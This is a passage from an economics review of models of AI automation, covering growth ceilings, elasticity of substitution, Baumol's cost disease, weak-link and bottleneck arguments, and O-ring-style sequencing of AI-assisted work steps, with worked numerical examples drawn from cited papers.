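Experiments suggest a gain of about 30 percent on individual tasks. The figures for the share of tasks exposed come from Eloundou's team. If half of an industry's tasks are exposed and adoption in its country rises by 40 percentage points in ten years, the industry would gain 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6 percent. Filippucci and colleagues put these gains into a model of trade among 76 countries and 45 industries, fitted to the OECD's table for 2019.

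In the central scenario, firms take up AI about as fast as they took up computers and the internet, and AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person in OECD countries. It adds 0.03 to 0.4 points with slow adoption and 0.2 to 1.2 points with fast adoption. The slow scenario also assumes language models with 2023 abilities, which is already far out of date.

Tracing matters a great deal for Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD, where up to half of the gain from AI comes from abroad through cheaper imports. But when Filippucci and colleagues assumed that one country at a time made no use of AI, that country still got cheaper imports while its exporters lost sales to competitors whose costs had fallen. The loss was largest for countries that export finance, software and similar services.

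The model holds the ratio of employment to population constant. It also leaves out the cost of producing AI because it assumes that competition will pass the savings on to the firms that use AI.

*Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (Dueñas and Mandel, 2026) simulates 163 industries in 49 countries and regions, using EXIOBASE data for 2022. It raises productivity by 35 percent over ten years in industries that supply digital goods and services, and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. In the model, firms gradually adjust their prices, purchases and hiring. Workers move toward better-paid industries, and move more easily between industries that use a similar mix of inputs.

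Digital inputs can be modeled in two ways. In one, a firm buys them like any other supply and can't easily use them in place of workers (the elasticity of substitution is 0.33). In the other, 49 exposed industries combine them directly with labor and capital, and the elasticity is 0.80. For the European Union, gross output, which counts sales between firms, rises by about 4 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second, while GDP rises by about 3 percent in both. Easier substitution therefore increases sales between firms without adding much to final output.

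In Dueñas and Mandel's simulation, digital industries attract workers, especially from services. Hours in digital industries rise by 8 to 10 percent for some skill groups in some countries, while services lose less than 1 percent of their hours. Total pay falls in most other industries, often by more than hours do. The simulation can't estimate unemployment because it fixes each country's supply of labor at each skill level. Pay gaps persist to the end of the simulation, however, and Dueñas and Mandel think these could lead to unemployment where workers can't move to the growing industries.

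Lennox and Dixon's model of Australia, which covers 45 industries and 97 occupations, is the most informative about how exposure turns into hours of work removed. For each task, firms choose the cheapest of three methods: a person alone, a person with AI, or equipment and AI with no person. Lennox and Dixon base AI's potential on official Australian scores, which rate assistance and automation separately. The average worker's occupation scores 0.64 for assistance and 0.38 for automation.

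Once AI is fully in use, which is expected to take about two decades, people do 46.7 percent of their former tasks with AI, and AI does only 9.1 percent without them. The automated share is about a quarter of what automation scores alone suggest, because AI can also help a person do many of the tasks it could do by itself, often at lower cost, and AI services themselves cost money. If this is roughly right, an analyst who put automation scores directly into the formula for remaining embodied labor would remove far too many hours. But the scores date from 2025, and AI that does more work alone would move tasks from assistance to automation.

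GDP rises by 29.8 percent in the main scenario. About a third of that comes from doing tasks more efficiently and the rest mostly from additional buildings and equipment. Households consume only 16.2 percent more, because much of the new output goes into investment. The labor share falls from 60.0 to 52.4 percent of GDP. Clerical, administrative and sales jobs decline, while most manual occupations grow. Changes in tasks within occupations amount to about two thirds of current work.

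The size of these gains depends on how many tasks are assumed to see very large improvements from AI, an assumption with little evidence behind it. Assuming more such tasks rather than fewer roughly doubled the GDP gain. The workforce is the same size in every version because Lennox and Dixon assume no unemployment and no change in how much people choose to work.

### A wage floor and foreign AI agents

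*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a small economy in which foreign AI agents, software that carries out whole tasks, can reduce paid hours. The economy has exporters, local services such as accounting and customer support, and activities such as personal care that only people can do. Exporters and local services hand tasks to the agents whenever the agents cost less than local workers. Displaced workers move to the remaining jobs, and wages can fall. Once wages reach the level below which people would rather not take a job, further displacement reduces paid hours.

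The effect on the country's income depends on how the buyer and the foreign supplier split the savings. Suppose a local worker does a task for $10 and an agent does it at almost no cost. If the supplier captures 15 percent of the saving, the buyer pays $1.50. Using Brazil's national accounts, Levy Yeyati calculates that once wages are at the floor and the supplier's share is above about 0.15, handing more local-service work to agents lowers domestic value added, however little the agents cost to run. A business could save almost 85 percent on a task while the country became poorer, because displaced workers lose their income and spend less on other local services, and part of what customers pay now goes abroad.

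The threshold for exporters is about 0.66, because lower costs let them sell more abroad and earn the foreign currency that pays for the agents. Households may also consume more on a lower income if agents make local services cheap enough. Levy Yeyati had no data on how suppliers and buyers split the savings, or on how many tasks agents have taken over. His accounts for Brazil also predate generative AI. The thresholds show when adoption starts to do harm, but there is no way yet to tell which side of them Brazil is on.

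Filippucci and colleagues find that adopting AI makes countries richer partly because they assume that competition passes the savings on to users. In Levy Yeyati's model, suppliers keep some of the savings and take them abroad. For jobs, the decisive difference is his model's wage floor. As long as wages are above it, everyone stays employed, as in the models of Australia and of world trade, and displaced workers move into care and personal services. Autor and Salomons found net job growth in decades when customers and new demand created more work than machines removed, so their data contain little evidence about what happens once wages reach a floor.

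## Do a few stages that still need people limit the whole economy?

A few stages that still need people can hold back a whole economy if firms and buyers can't easily do without what those stages produce. How far output can rise before it reaches that limit depends on how easily other things can replace those products (the elasticity of substitution) and on whether workers can move from the automated stages to the remaining ones. Economists mostly agree on this, but they disagree about whether the number of stages that need people will keep falling, and some of their forecasts differ by decades as a result.

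### How high output can rise

Imagine an economy with n stages of equal weight. Stage i produces yᵢ, and every stage produces one unit to begin with. Economists usually combine the stages with this formula:

Y = [(y₁^(−r) + y₂^(−r) + … + yₙ^(−r)) / n]^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

Y is total output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between any two stages. When σ is between zero and one, r is positive, so a stage's term shrinks as the stage's output grows.

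Now suppose machines give a share β of the stages unlimited output. Their terms fall to zero, and only the other (1 − β)n terms are left. If each of the remaining stages produces y, then

Y = [(1 − β) × y^(−r)]^(−1/r) = y × (1 − β)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If the freed workers can't move, y stays at one and total output rises by a factor of

(1 − β)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If they all move, each remaining stage has 1/(1 − β) times as many workers as before. Assume that its output rises in proportion. Then y is 1/(1 − β), and total output rises by a factor of

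(1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ))

These are ceilings. The automated stages already have unlimited output, so better machines there cannot add anything.

| Elasticity (σ) | 90% of stages automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move | 99% automated, workers stay | 99% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

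To start with the row for zero, suppose that making a coat has ten equal stages and machines have taken over all but shearing. If the workers from the other stages can't shear, the economy makes no more coats than before, and nine in ten workers have nothing to do. If they all become shearers, the economy makes ten times as many.

At an elasticity of 0.5, firms can partly make up for scarce human work by using more output from the automated stages. Each finished product then needs only a tenth as much from the human stage as before, so the original shearers can support ten times the output. If the whole workforce moved to shearing, it could support a hundred times the original output.

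Embodied labor is the same whether or not the freed workers move. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenth of the former hours make ten times the output, or all the former hours make a hundred times the output. Either way, each unit embodies 1 percent of the labor it used to. The general formula is

remaining embodied labor = (1 − β)^(1/(1 − σ)) × original embodied labor

A coat that embodied twenty hours of work would still embody two hours if the elasticity were zero, as the usual calculation assumes, but only twelve minutes if it were 0.5. The movement of workers determines employment and total output but doesn't change how many hours go into each coat.

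### Baumol's cost disease and large shocks

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how an economy approaches such a ceiling. Factories become more productive and can pay higher wages. Barbers cut hair no faster, but barbershops have to raise wages too, or the barbers will leave for the factories, so haircuts become more expensive compared with factory goods. If people keep buying haircuts, a growing share of spending and work goes to the industries that improve least, and total growth slows toward their rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

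For example, suppose two industries each receive half of all spending, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and workers move freely. If one becomes 100 times as productive, its share of spending falls from 50 to 9 percent. Total output rises to 3.3 times its old level, and it could not exceed 4 times that level however productive the industry became.

In this example, the industry's weight shrinks as productivity grows. If the weight stayed at one half, Hulten's theorem would imply that output rises tenfold, the square root of 100.

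David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi corrected for this in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). Their correction adds a second term:

log gain in output ≈ w × g + ½ × w′ × g²

In this formula, g is the logarithm of the productivity gain, w is the industry's starting weight, and w′ is the rate at which that weight changes as g rises. In the example, w is 0.5 and w′ is −0.125. If one industry's productivity doubles, Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 41 percent, while the corrected formula gives 37 percent, which matches the exact answer. For the hundredfold improvement, the corrected formula gives output of 2.7 times its old level, while the exact answer is 3.3 times, so two terms aren't accurate enough for a change that large.

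When industries are complements, the correction reduces the estimated effects of good shocks and increases those of bad ones. Baqaee and Farhi found that it nearly tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. They also estimated that Baumol's effect reduced cumulative US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by about 20 percentage points.

### The argument that weak links will slow growth

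Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They showed that the tasks hardest to improve can limit growth even when AI does nearly everything else, but that growth can still explode if AI takes over all the work of making both goods and new ideas.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, later tried to put numbers on this with his colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call complementary tasks "weak links," because total output depends most on the scarcest ones. They first ask what would happen if AI could do certain tasks in unlimited amounts tomorrow. Instead of counting tasks, they use s, the share of GDP that those tasks account for:

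gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the same formula as the ceiling for workers who stay where they are, with s in place of β. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. Unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they assume receives half of labor's pay and therefore a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain is 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) relies partly on this figure, and also on the points that AI cannot create land and that organizations and politics change slowly.

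The 19 percent figure applies if office workers who lose their jobs add nothing elsewhere. If they instead doubled the amount of manual work, while the stock of buildings and machines stayed the same, the formula would give a gain of about 48 percent, which is still modest for an economy with unlimited cognitive work. Firms in such an economy would presumably build more factories and machines, which neither figure accounts for.

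The best evidence for weak links in Jones and Tonetti's work is that the share of business income going to owners of computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. This happened even though computers are in nearly every workplace and a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computer prices fell faster than firms found uses for the machines, as expected when the elasticity is below one. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person has had to decide which matrix to invert.

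### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast tasks had moved from people to machines in the past. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that had been essential in each sector for decades and estimate what fraction of each task machines did in various years. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

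By one estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If no more tasks had passed to machines after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost. On this account, growth came mostly from giving machines more tasks rather than from improving them at the tasks they already did.

Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic," and the results depend heavily on it. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The elasticity matters less here. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the minimum loss from stopping automation in 1950 would be 57 percent of productivity growth.

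Their model of the future has a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of which funds research, and research improves machines enough for them to take over more tasks, including research tasks. They ran the model with two rates of improvement. Under the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business. Under the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year.

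| | Machines improve as in all private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rate at which tasks pass to machines | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | 4% a year |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

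The model stops making sense well before income becomes infinite, because land and energy would limit output. The more useful result is that the acceleration takes a long time even when machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have.

A simple approximation shows why the two runs differ so much. The strength of the feedback is roughly

(improvement in people's own productivity + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

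where x is the rate at which the remaining tasks pass to machines. Growth eventually explodes if the result is above one. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5 percent more productive each year and that total output grows 3 percent. With x at 1.7 percent and an elasticity of 0.3, the result is about 1. With x at 4 percent it is about 2.

Each run has three versions. In one, machines can never do 3 percent of tasks. In another, the share left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. In the third, machines do everything by some date. If machines never take over the last tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines do take them over, growth explodes. But when machines improve only as fast as they have across private business, all three versions give nearly identical growth for the next 75 years. National growth figures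 could therefore look normal for decades whether or not the last human tasks eventually disappear.

The numbers are also still changing. According to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a later version of the work has an elasticity of 0.2 and growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fast run. When Jones presented his results in May 2026, he concluded that growth could explode, but slowly. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race sponsored by the US military's research agency.

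### Work that growth can do without

Some human work could last indefinitely without limiting economic growth. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power. He divides work into bottleneck work, which is necessary for unlimited growth, and supplementary work, which is not.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, restates the definition formally. A kind of work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the additional output from one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Producing energy is plausibly a bottleneck. Playing the violin at weddings is probably supplementary, because the rest of the economy could keep growing with a fixed number of violinists.

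Unlike a bottleneck stage in a value chain, bottleneck work as Restrepo defines it can be done by people or machines. In his model, machines do all of it as computing power grows, while people may keep some supplementary work. People's wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and the labor share of the whole economy falls toward zero.

Under Restrepo's distinction, a figure for remaining embodied labor doesn't by itself show that people still limit growth. A wedding with a live violinist embodies some human work however good machines get, but that work needn't slow the production of steel or medicine. The forecast that every value chain will run without people is therefore a much stronger claim than the forecast that people will stop limiting growth.

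Bara changes one of Restrepo's assumptions by supposing that physical work takes machines far more computing power than cognitive work, because seeing, moving and handling objects are hard for them. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. In his numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as an hour of cognitive work, and global computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92.

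These dates depend almost entirely on how fast computing power grows. If computing power doubled every year, the same calculation would give about 3 years for cognitive work and 27 for physical work. Bara calls his parameters rough estimates, and the example is best read as showing how a large difference in difficulty becomes a delay.

He also shows that if machines could never do some essential physical task, workers would keep a constant share of national income. That result assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between cognitive and physical work, which fixes each one's share of spending. If the elasticity were below one, unlimited cognitive work would make physical work the scarce input. Total output would then have a ceiling, and the share of income going to people doing the last essential task would rise toward 100 percent.

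### What happens when the remaining share keeps shrinking

The ceilings so far assume that β is fixed. Suppose instead that the share of stages that need people shrinks by x percent a year, and that freed workers move to the stages that are left. The ceiling then rises by about

x/(1 − σ) percent a year

At an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling on output rises by 2.4 percent a year if the human share shrinks by 1.7 percent a year, and by 29 percent a year if the share shrinks by 20 percent. Even at an elasticity of zero, the ceiling rises as fast as the human share shrinks, so complementary stages put a firm limit on output only if automation stops spreading.

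Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use this kind of reasoning in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* to argue that growth could accelerate very quickly. Their model has several research sectors, and a discovery in one makes research in the others more productive. Better technology speeds up research directly, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find.

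In one paper's simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 percent automated. The model reaches a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not overturn the conclusion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

The contrast with Jones and Tonetti arises largely because they base the speed of automation on seventy years of tractors, assembly lines and software, while Davidson and colleagues use recent trends in AI. The older record has the advantage of including many technologies that turned out slower than people expected, but AI, unlike tractors, learns many tasks at once. The six-year result also depends on AI doing all of software research. If people still had to do one essential step, the ceiling formula would apply to that research too.

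Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, explain why the remaining share might keep shrinking. In their model, doing a task produces data that AI uses to get better at it. This happens even when people do the task, so workers gradually train the AI that replaces them. If tasks are complements, machines end up doing nearly everything.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose automation stopped with people still doing some tasks. Data would keep accumulating, and machines would keep getting better at the tasks they already did. By Baumol's logic, human work would become more and more expensive compared with machines. But data about the human tasks would also accumulate, so machines would get better at those too. Eventually a machine would be cheaper for at least one of them, so automation could not have stopped.

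The effect that Baumol thought would slow growth also encourages automation, because the most expensive human tasks are the most profitable to automate. If machines' abilities stay fixed, strong complementarity between tasks raises wages. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, wages rise at first but then stagnate, because the number of tasks left to people keeps falling.

Full automation is also slow in Farboodi and colleagues' model. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls as a power law, in proportion to time raised to a negative power. For example, if the share fell as one over time and took 20 years to reach 10 percent, it would take 200 years to reach 1 percent. If firms can invest in more capital, growth in the model becomes infinite in finite time.

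The weak point is the assumption that data can make machines ever more productive at every task. Farboodi and colleagues assume that the benefit machines get from data on any task has a minimum above zero, which rules out the jobs that Jones and Tonetti think machines might never do. Tasks also differ in how much data they produce. A machine could learn a lot from a million deliveries, but merger negotiations are far rarer, and much of what matters in them goes unrecorded. Data from related tasks might fill that gap. Farboodi and colleagues find that full automation follows at any elasticity if machines can learn each task from others through some chain of similar tasks.

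*GATE* (2025) is a simulation model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. It links spending on chips and research to computing power, computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic output. Some of the output pays for more chips and research. Users can choose their own assumptions, including the computing power needed for full automation and how hard it is to replace human work.

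GATE can run with freed workers either moving smoothly to the remaining tasks or leaving the workforce for good, the two cases in the ceiling formulas. It can also include a resource in fixed supply, such as land, so output may still reach a limit after machines have replaced people. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model's list of tasks is simple and never changes. AI is also the model's only source of productivity growth. GATE is useful for working out what follows from a belief about full automation, but a user who enters a finite amount of computing power for full automation has already assumed that the human share can reach zero.

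Bayesian Investor argues that the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, and writes that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weakest links are no longer human. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be rewiring old buildings, caring for patients with dementia and teaching kindergarten for several decades.

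A slow stage run by machines would also limit the rest of the economy, and a lower elasticity of substitution between stages would still tighten that limit. But firms can build more machines much faster than a country can raise and train more workers, so this limit would not last nearly as long. Energy, land or mineral supplies might then become the main limits.

The two camps therefore disagree about whether the share of work that needs people stays fixed at some level above zero or keeps shrinking, and if it shrinks, how fast. Neither past growth rates nor the elasticity can settle this. The most direct evidence would be about the hardest tasks, such as whether machines can do them outside a demonstration and at what cost. Anthropic's finding that robots can do far more physical tasks than they can do cheaply is evidence of this kind. It is consistent with a large remaining share today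 and with a fast decline if robot costs fall.

### How easily firms replace a missing input

If the human share stops shrinking, the height of the ceiling depends on σ. Natural disasters are a good way to estimate σ because they cut off suppliers for reasons unrelated to their customers.

In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2019), Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar studied how the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake affected Japanese-owned factories in the United States that relied on parts from Japan. In the months after the earthquake, output at these factories fell by about the same proportion as their imports. They estimated that the elasticity of substitution was about 0.2 between Japanese parts and other materials, and close to zero between materials and the combination of labor and equipment. In the short run, these factories used inputs in nearly fixed proportions,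 as Leontief assumed.

In *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), Vasco Carvalho and colleagues studied firms in Japan. In the year after the earthquake, sales growth fell by three to four percentage points at firms with suppliers in the disaster area, and those firms' own customers were also affected. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster cut Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points the following year. Yet they estimated much higher elasticities of substitution than those for the American factories, at about 0.6 between materials and a firm's own labor and capital, and about 1.2 between materials from different suppliers.

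Part of the gap comes from how long firms have to adjust. A car plant that loses a supplier in March can't redesign the car by April, but it may find another source within a year. Studies over longer periods find still more flexibility. In *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability* (2023), Alessandra Peter and Cian Ruane used India's trade liberalization to estimate how factories changed their mix of materials over several years, and found an elasticity of substitution well above one.

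Jones and Tonetti instead rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor. They cite an analysis of many earlier studies with an average of 0.3, and two recent studies with ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these, because a firm that substitutes machines for workers can also change which tasks the machines do. This is a reasonable argument for choosing 0.3, but the estimates do not measure how easily one supplier's product can replace another's.

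These estimates imply very different limits on output. If 90 percent of stages are automated and freed workers cannot move, output can rise to at most 1.8 times its old level with an elasticity of 0.2, or 32 times with 0.6. With an elasticity of one or above, output has no limit.

Some of the high estimates, though, measure how easily a firm can switch between suppliers or similar materials, so they don't settle whether a few stages that still need people would limit the whole economy. A coat factory that loses its weaver can buy cloth from another weaver, but it can't replace cloth with buttons. If every weaver still needed people, switching between them wouldn't help. The estimates also come from fairly modest changes in supply and prices, while the ceiling formula requires the elasticity to stay the same as some inputs become unlimited. Nobody has data on a change like that.

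Substitution can also happen between finished products. If shearing were the last human stage in making a wool coat, buyers could switch to fleece, which is made from plastic. The wool coat would still embody some labor, but people could keep warm without that labor. Over a few years this switching is limited, because factories and habits change slowly. Over several decades it may matter more than anything a coat factory could do with its own inputs. An elasticity measured in the months after an earthquake is therefore a poor guide to a forecast for 2050.

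## Does the order of steps affect which ones are automated?

The limit that human stages place on output depends on how many remain, regardless of their order. But order probably affects which steps firms automate, at least within one job. When AI does several steps in a row, a person can check the final result instead of every step, so a step is more likely to go to AI if AI also does the neighboring steps well. Data on AI use show this pattern, though only weakly. There is little direct evidence on whether it also holds between firms.

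### When one mistake spoils the product

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production in which every task has to go well for the product to keep its value. The name comes from the seals that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Let q be the average share of a product's full value that survives a worker's task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always takes 5 percent off the value. Expected output is then proportional to

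q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In Kremer's model, a product made in ten tasks keeps about 60 percent of its full value if each task is done at 95 percent quality, and about 90 percent if each is done at 99 percent. The model assumes that a firm can't make up for poor work by hiring more people. For example, two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. Improving one task is worth more when the others are done well, so the firms with the best workers bid the most for another good worker.

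It also matters when mistakes are found. Suppose each of ten tasks takes an hour and ruins the product 5 percent of the time. If nobody can spot a ruined product until the end, each sound one takes 16.7 hours of work. If workers discard ruined pieces after every task, it takes 13.4 hours, because an early mistake wastes little labor. Late mistakes waste the most labor, so in the version of Kremer's model with checks between stages, the most reliable workers do the last tasks. Rembrandt, for example, painted the face and hands after his assistants had prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure. By the same logic, a firm whose machines made more mistakes than its workers would use the machines early in the sequence, although Kremer was writing about workers of different skill.

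### Concentrating on what is left

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

The aleximas essay sets out the algebra. A worker with h hours does a task at quality a × (hours spent on it), and a machine does it at a fixed quality θ. With n tasks and an evenly divided day, the worker produces (ah/n)ⁿ. After machines take over k tasks, output is

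θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose the job has five tasks and the worker's original quality on each is 1. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has 25 percent more time for each of the other four, which multiplies output by 1.25⁴, or 2.44. Output would be no lower even if the machine did its task only 41 percent as well as the worker did.

The same formula shows what the worker adds when only one task is left. These figures ignore the cost of the machines:

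| Machine quality (θ) | Output if the worker does the last task | Output if a machine does it | Worker's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 405 | 243 | 162 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 0 |

In this example, better machines make the worker more valuable until machine quality reaches 4. Beyond that her contribution shrinks, and it falls to zero once a machine can do the last task as well as someone who spends all day on it. Gans warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker may be worth more but the employer also has a better alternative to her.

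The aleximas essay adds that firms have more reason to pay for automating the last task in a job than one task out of twenty, since only the last one saves a salary. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that firms might wait until tools for the other nineteen tasks exist elsewhere, then replace the worker all at once.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when tasks are complements. The size of the overstatement depends on how much quality keeps improving as workers spend more time on a task. A bookkeeper with five times as long to reconcile an account won't do it five times as well, so real gains are probably much smaller than those in the table. Whether firms also need fewer workers depends on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper.

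### One check at the end of a run

Gans and Goldfarb's tasks could come in any order. Demirer and colleagues make order matter by looking at who checks the work. In their model, a firm can get a step done in three ways:

- A person does it by hand.
- AI assists. It attempts the step, a person checks the result, and they repeat this until it is right. If one check takes t minutes and AI succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q.
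- AI automates the step as part of a run of consecutive steps, and a person checks only the last one.

The expected human time for a run is

(time to check the last step) ÷ (q of the first step × … × q of the last step)

This example uses the data scientist's five steps again. The numbers for the middle three steps come from an example by Demirer and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes per check | AI succeeds | Cheapest method for the step alone |
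|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | 20 | 10 | 20% | By hand, 20 |
| 2. Fetch the data | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 3. Build the analysis | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 4. Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI with a check, 4.4 |
| 5. Present it | 30 | 15 | 10% | By hand, 30 |

Doing everything by hand takes 89 minutes. If the firm picks the fastest method for each step separately, the work takes 85.4 minutes. If AI instead does steps 2 to 4 as one run, it gets all three right 26 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the worker checks the report about four times on average, at four minutes a check. The three steps then take 15.6 minutes instead of 35.4, and the whole job takes 65.6 minutes.

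The analysis takes the worker six minutes by hand, but checking it would take her 11.7 minutes if AI did only that step. AI still does the analysis because doing it by hand would break up the run of automated steps, and she would then have to fetch the data by hand too.

The result relies on the assumption that checking a report takes four minutes no matter how many earlier steps AI did, and that the check catches every mistake. This is optimistic, since an error in the fetched data can be hard to see in a finished report. Demirer and colleagues note that a small extra cost for each added step would not change the logic. But in this example, if checking any run took more than about nine minutes, the firm would do better without one.

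### Thresholds

The same steps can be worth automating in one order but not in another. In a second example from Demirer and colleagues, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, AI isn't worth using at all, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI does both with a single check, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes.

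Better AI can also change very little for a long time. Take just the analysis and the report, and suppose that AI's chance of getting the analysis right is its chance on the report raised to the eleventh power:

| AI succeeds at the report | AI succeeds at the analysis | Cheapest arrangement | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 0% | Both by hand | 14.0 |
| 50% | About 0% | Both by hand | 14.0 |
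| 70% | 2% | AI drafts the report | 11.7 |
| 90% | 31% | AI drafts the report | 10.4 |
| 95% | 57% | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 |
| 99% | 90% | AI does both, with one check | 4.5 |

Up to 50 percent, improvements in AI save no time. Between 50 and about 92 percent, each further improvement saves less time than the last. Above that, AI takes over the analysis too, and the time required drops quickly. Extrapolating from the gain between 70 and 90 percent would badly underestimate the next gain. Across a whole economy, workflows would probably reach their thresholds at different times, so the total time saved might rise more smoothly.

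### Three tests

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two sets of workflows: the task lists of 872 occupations in O*NET, and 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, which practitioners documented step by step for the American Productivity & Quality Center. They took the exposure of each O*NET task from Eloundou's human raters and used a 2025 release of the Anthropic Economic Index to identify which tasks people were using Claude for.

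| Prediction | Occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done with AI form runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orderings | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random orderings |
| A step is more likely to involve AI if the step next to it does | 11 percentage points more likely, or 4 to 6 among similar occupations or tasks | Too few cases to test |
| Workflows whose exposed steps are scattered use less AI | No detectable effect | A one-standard-deviation increase in scatter goes with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use |

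A neighboring step's effect of 4 to 6 points is fairly large, given that only 13 percent of all O*NET tasks involve AI. Steps two places away had almost no effect in comparisons between similar occupations or tasks. The average run is short, since a single step done with AI counts as a run of one, but the usage data predate the models of 2026, and runs may well be longer now.

The third result has weakened. In the abstract of their February 2026 version, Demirer and colleagues reported that scattered exposure lowers AI use at the level of jobs. In the October version, they found the effect only in the documented business processes. They think this is because those processes have a recorded order.

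O*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks, so Demirer and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, order each occupation's tasks. The model might put tasks on similar subjects side by side. If people also tend to use AI for similar subjects, runs of AI use would appear even where no real sequence exists. To check the model's ordering, Demirer and colleagues shuffled 345 documented processes and had the model restore them. It put 70 percent of neighboring pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On records of real cases from eight processes, including police fines, sepsis care and loan applications, it got 68 percent right. That is much better than chance, but the first two tests depend entirely on which steps are neighbors.

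The business processes avoid this problem, but they carry no information on AI use. Steps therefore took their labels from the O*NET task with the most similar wording, and only 15 percent had a close enough match to get any. Neighboring steps often have similar wording and could match the same task, which might create runs by itself. The size of the scatter effect also varied a lot with how strict the matching was.

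None of the tests shows why AI use clusters. The usage data don't record whether anyone checked the work halfway through a run, so Demirer and colleagues counted assistance and automation together. The clusters fit their explanation that runs reduce checking, but they would also fit a simpler one, that a person who has Claude open for one step keeps using it for the next. Demirer and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causal effects.

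### From steps to firms

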